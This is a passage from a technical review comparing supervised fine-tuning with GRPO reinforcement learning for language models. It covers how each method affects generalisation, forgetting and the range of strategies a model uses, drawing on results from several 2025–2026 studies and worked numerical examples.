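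For SFT, they collected answers from two sources, the larger model Qwen3-14B and the model they had just trained with GRPO. With one correct answer per prompt, SFT about equalled GRPO on maths but fell behind on general reasoning. They then increased the amount of SFT data:

| SFT data | Number of answers | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer per prompt | About 15,000 | Behind GRPO |
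| One correct answer for each prompt that GRPO had solved | About 10,000 | Better than the first row |
| As many correct answers as GRPO produced | About 39,000 | Slightly behind GRPO |
| As many answers as GRPO produced, including wrong ones | About 138,000 | About equal to GRPO |
| The same number, 90% from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B | About 138,000 | Ahead of GRPO |

Much of SFT's apparent weakness in this experiment therefore came from training on too few answers. Larger datasets also contained more of the rare methods for solving a problem. Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods in each answer, and it identified 138 methods. Models trained on more answers used the rare methods more often on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test, and solved more questions with them.

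Most answers in the largest datasets were wrong, yet adding these wrong answers improved general reasoning. Hou and colleagues suggest that they still contain correct intermediate steps. If so, this data's value did not depend entirely on a checker filtering out mistakes.

But the best data came largely from the GRPO-trained model, which supplied 70% of the best mixture with one answer per prompt and 90% at full scale. A developer following this recipe would therefore have to run reinforcement learning first. The experiment is good evidence that SFT can transfer what another copy of the model learned through reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence that SFT can replace reinforcement learning. The recipe also takes a lot of compute. For the datasets with one answer per prompt, each source model generated up to 128 answers to a question to find a correct one.

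A second experiment, on Qwen3-8B-Base, suggests that SFT matched GRPO rather than beat it. GRPO averaged 42.5 on general reasoning. SFT scored 42.1 with answers from the GRPO-trained model, 39.7 with answers from Qwen3-14B, and 42.6 with an equal mixture of the two. The mixture was the best of five SFT datasets, so its 0.1 lead over GRPO is very weak evidence that SFT is better.

Some of the difference in general reasoning scores may come from learning to format answers properly, which is useful but isn't what most people mean by generalisation. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten choices, so guessing should score about 10%. The base model scored 9.2% and the GRPO-trained model 45.7%, but SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per prompt scored 1.1%. That is so far below guessing that the SFT model was probably failing to give its answers in a form the scoring software could read. This benchmark alone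 puts the SFT model 3.7 points behind the GRPO model on the 12-benchmark average, on which GRPO's total gain over the base model was 10 points.

### When demonstrations left little to gain

Hou and colleagues asked whether SFT could match reinforcement learning. Sagtani and Garg studied how much reinforcement learning could add after SFT. Before the full run, they fixed their hypotheses and the wording they would use to describe gains of different sizes.

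Each of their tasks shows the settings and log excerpts of a faulty training job. The model must name the fault, calculate related quantities and correct the settings, and a program gives credit for each part. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with two passes through 1,200 correct answers, with 60 steps of GRPO, or with both:

| Training | Hard tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
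| GRPO alone | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |

The main test covered the two task types where Sagtani and Garg expected GRPO to help most. On the hard tasks, GRPO raised the SFT model's score by 0.22 points (95% interval −0.06 to +0.51). On the altered tasks, which used new wording and variants kept out of training, it raised the score by 0.33 points (interval +0.02 to +0.68).

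The SFT model still had about 17 points left to gain on the hard tasks. Sagtani and Garg suggest that GRPO couldn't gain them because the remaining errors were systematic. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that SFT had not fully solved, three attempts by the SFT model all got the same score. GRPO learns nothing from a group whose attempts all score the same.

Three attempts are too few to show how often all eight attempts in a group get the same score. If one attempt in six on every task scored differently from the rest, three attempts would all agree on about 58% of tasks, close to the observed 59%, but eight would agree on only 23%. GRPO training also sampled at a higher temperature than testing did, which should have produced more variation. Sagtani and Garg present their explanation as a hypothesis, and it needs a test on tasks where the remaining errors vary.

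The GRPO run was also very small. At 16 prompts per step, it covered 960 prompts, fewer than the number of training tasks, while SFT went through all the tasks twice. The GRPO run used a low learning rate and one random seed, and the whole full-scale study cost $5.44 in computing. The demonstrations were perfect because the program that created each task also produced its answer. With noisier demonstrations, a larger model or a longer run, GRPO might add much more. Still, the result supports obtaining demonstrations first when they are this good, and then requiring the reinforcement learning stage to show a gain over the SFT model on new tasks.

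### Comparisons that reinforcement learning won

Besides the DafnyBench result, several experiments favour reinforcement learning. *No Labels, No Problem* (Marsili and Gkioxari, 2025) contains one of the closest comparisons, because both methods used text from the same source. Marsili and Gkioxari trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about the positions and sizes of objects in images by writing a plan and a short Python program. Software checked the format and whether the program ran. Another language model judged whether the logic was sound, whether the plan covered the relevant properties and positions of the objects, and whether the code followed the plan.

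The SFT version was the original model trained to copy those outputs from the reinforcement learning run that scored at least 0.7 out of 1.

| Benchmark | SFT on accepted outputs | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Omni3D-Bench, 3D spatial reasoning | 38.3 | 44.0 |
| RoboSpatial, spatial reasoning for robots | 64.5 | 69.5 |
| CountBenchQA, counting | 74.5 | 75.9 |

On Omni3D-Bench, SFT barely improved on the untrained model's 37.5, which suggests that reinforcement learning's advantage did not come only from access to good outputs. Some of those outputs were flawed, though, because a program with a logical error could still score above 0.7. The test had only 100 questions, so a gap of 5.7 points is roughly six answers. The judging model agreed with human labels on 87% of 100 outputs, so the experiment tested learning from an imperfect judge more than learning from a compiler.

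In *Soft-SVeRL*, SFT had a different advantage, because its teacher was much larger than the model that checked answers for reinforcement learning. Both methods used instruction-following prompts with no maths, but they had opposite effects on maths:

| Training | Instruction following | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 87.6% | 35.7% |
| SFT | 81.9% | 83.6% | 31.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 84.2% | 89.6% | 39.3% |

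In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with each method on the same dataset. Both models scored higher on all eight benchmarks after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Some of the gaps were large because SFT had made the model worse. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before training, 30.1% after SFT and 76.1% after reinforcement learning.

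The work of Hou and colleagues suggests that some of these gaps would shrink if SFT used more answers per task, written by a model closer to the one being trained. But many developers would use SFT on a stronger model's answers, and in these experiments that made the model lose abilities it already had.

### Why a model's own text disturbs less

Researchers call such a loss forgetting. A common explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own current outputs, so it needs to change the model less. *Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) reviews earlier work that found more forgetting in models whose output distributions had a higher KL divergence from the base model's.

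The source of the training text can greatly affect how much a model has to change. Suppose a model answers a question with the correct text A 30% of the time and the correct text B 10% of the time, and is almost always wrong otherwise. The always-correct policy closest to the model keeps A and B in the same ratio, at about 75% and 25%. Its KL divergence from the model is about ln(1/0.4), or 0.92. If an SFT teacher instead always writes C, a correct answer the model would produce once in 1,000 attempts, copying the teacher perfectly gives a divergence of ln(1,000), or 6.9. Both policies are always right on this question, but copying the teacher requires a much larger change, which is more likely to affect other questions.

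Liang and colleagues show how copying correct answers can lead to errors elsewhere. They separate an answer's meaning from its style. For example, "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" have the same meaning but different styles. In their simplified model, SFT and reinforcement learning push the meaning in the same direction, but SFT also copies the teacher's style.

Style can change the meaning of a model's answer because the model outputs its single most likely text. Suppose "no" has a total probability of 60%, split evenly between two wordings, and "yes" has 40%, with 36 points on one wording. The model will answer "yes", because 36% is more than 30%, even though "no" is more likely overall. If an SFT teacher uses one fixed wording for "yes" and several for "no", training the model to copy the teacher can create this imbalance, which can then spread to an older task with similar inputs.

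Liang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, SFT introduces errors on a task the model had already mastered, while reinforcement learning introduces none. Their model is a simple classifier with one-token answers. The proof assumes that the model starts with no preference among styles and that reinforcement learning uses the exact average reward. A real language model starts with many preferences, and reinforcement learning on a few sampled attempts could strengthen them by chance.

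### Which strategies each method reinforces

A theorem published in October 2026 describes forgetting in terms of strategies, such as solving a problem by algebra or by trying every possibility. In Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a policy first picks a strategy z and then writes an answer. For a new prompt x′, each training prompt xᵢ has a weight c(x′, xᵢ), which is larger when the model represents the two prompts similarly. Training favours these strategies on the new prompt:

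$$S_{\text{RL}}(x') = \arg\max_z \sum_i c(x', x_i)\,\mathbb{1}[z \text{ works on } x_i], \qquad S_{\text{SFT}}(x') = \arg\max_z \sum_i c(x', x_i)\,\mathbb{1}[z \text{ is the one demonstrated on } x_i]$$

Reinforcement learning counts support for every strategy that works, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) counts only the strategy used in each demonstration. After reinforcement learning, the model chooses among the favoured strategies in the same proportions as the base model did, while after SFT it uses only the strategies that the demonstrations support most.

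Suppose the base model uses search on 60% of attempts at a new prompt, algebra on 20% and estimation on 20%. Search and algebra both work on every training prompt, estimation works on none, and all the demonstrations use algebra. If the model carries out its chosen strategy perfectly, its success rate on the new prompt depends on which strategy the prompt requires:

| Strategy that the new prompt requires | Base model | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
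|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 60% | 75% | 0% |
| Algebra | 20% | 25% | 100% |
| Estimation | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Reinforcement learning preserves more of the base model's range of strategies than SFT here, but it still loses estimation because estimation earned no reward on any training prompt. SFT does much better if the demonstrations happen to use the strategy the new prompt requires.

The proof assumes unrelated training prompts and a tiny penalty for drifting from the base model. Without the penalty, which developers often omit, reinforcement learning in this example would drop algebra as well and use search every time. Researchers have seen a similar loss of variety in real runs.

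Hou and colleagues prove a related result for a very small attention model in which each question has K correct answers. SFT generalises to a solution method that supplies at least 1/log K of the training answers. On methods that supply less than 1/K, it succeeds at most half the time. Reinforcement learning succeeds on all of them, but only because the proof averages over every possible answer, including ones that a real run might never sample.

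Cheng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on maths. Reinforcement learning improved both models at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse, even though their training data was identical. SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B made Gemma worse on every task outside maths. It also made Qwen worse on many tasks, but Qwen's SFT version beat the versions trained with reinforcement learning on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Cheng and colleagues attribute this difference to Qwen's greater similarity to Qwen3-32B.

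The SFT runs used a learning rate 50 times that of the reinforcement learning runs. The two methods don't need the same rate, but a lower one might have reduced forgetting under SFT. A fair test of forgetting would use several learning rates and compare models that perform equally well on the new task.

### What changes inside the model

Shi and colleagues looked for the same contrast in the models' internal activity. They used a sparse crosscoder, which describes several models with one shared list of features, each a recurring pattern of activity. The base model and the trained models shared most features. SFT quickly added many specialised features and then changed little, whereas reinforcement learning made smaller changes throughout training.

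They also identified a small set of features that were more active when the reinforcement-trained model solved a problem the base model had failed. Disabling these features made the reinforcement-trained model worse on a range of tasks, and amplifying them improved the base model. These interventions are better evidence than the comparison alone because they show that the features affect performance.

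In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and identified the heads its answers depended on before and after training. After two passes through the data, 59.0% of the original heads still played a role under SFT, compared with 72.5% under reinforcement learning.

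In this experiment, the reinforcement-trained model kept more of its earlier abilities even though its outputs were further from the base model's by KL divergence. That conflicts with the idea that distance in outputs predicts forgetting. However, the reinforcement learning run started from the SFT model, so the experiment measures the effect of adding a second stage after SFT. That second stage may have restored some of what SFT disrupted. One small model and one task are not enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

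### Exceptions

If the source of the text causes most of the forgetting, SFT should forget less when its references resemble the model's own writing. Karan and colleagues tested this by rewriting expert solutions before training. At each step, the base model proposes a new version of part of the solution, with the expert's version available as a guide. The algorithm rejects the proposal if it no longer reaches the correct answer. Otherwise it accepts the proposal with probability

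$$A = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(\text{new})\,\kappa(\text{old} \mid \text{new})}{p(\text{old})\,\kappa(\text{new} \mid \text{old})}\right\}$$

where p is the base model's probability for a text and κ is the chance of proposing one version from the other. If proposals are equally likely in both directions, a version that the base model finds more probable always replaces the old one, while a version half as probable replaces it half the time. Over many steps, the solutions become more like the model's own writing but stay correct.

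On chemistry problems, the model learned more of the new task and kept more of its earlier abilities after SFT on the rewritten solutions than after SFT on the originals. Training on the rewritten solutions also beat an on-policy self-distillation method on both measures. So SFT doesn't have to cause heavy forgetting. The LiveCodeBench experiment by Hübotter and colleagues also supports this, because SFT on the model's own feedback-guided answers caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO did. Unlike GRPO, SFT can also start from solutions that the model would almost never find by itself.

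Gains from reinforcement learning don't always carry over to new settings either. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models in one of five environments, including a shopping website, a simulated household and a grid world, and then tested them in all five. Scores in the training environment rose by 15 to 79 points, but the average change in the other four ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 6.7. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on the shopping website fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in the grid world.

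Within one environment, the skills carried over well, and training on easy shopping tasks raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on hard ones by 60 points. Training in several environments in sequence caused little forgetting of the earlier ones. The results show that doing well on harder versions of a familiar task doesn't guarantee doing well in a new environment. The study had no SFT arm, so it doesn't show whether skills learned through RL or SFT would carry over better.

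### Conditions that favour each method

The choice between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning depends more on where the training text comes from, how often the model succeeds and what errors remain than on any general tendency of either method to memorise or generalise. The choices below are starting points, and a fairly small experiment could overturn any of them.

| Situation | Choice it favours | Result that would change the choice |
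|---|---|---|
| The model almost never succeeds, and good reference outputs exist | SFT first | Before any SFT, many groups of attempts contain both passes and failures |
| After SFT, attempts at the same task get different scores | Reinforcement learning as a second stage | More SFT at the same cost, or random rewards, gives an equal gain |
| After SFT, the model fails in the same way every time | Demonstrations aimed at those failures | Larger groups of attempts turn out to have mixed scores |
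| A similar model already solves the tasks | SFT on many of its answers to each task | SFT still trails reinforcement learning on new tasks with equal numbers of samples |
| References come from a very different model, and other abilities must survive | Reinforcement learning | SFT with rewritten references or a lower learning rate learns as much and forgets no more |
| Future tasks need strategies that the training tasks don't reward | A wider range of training tasks before either method | Tests on those future tasks show no loss |
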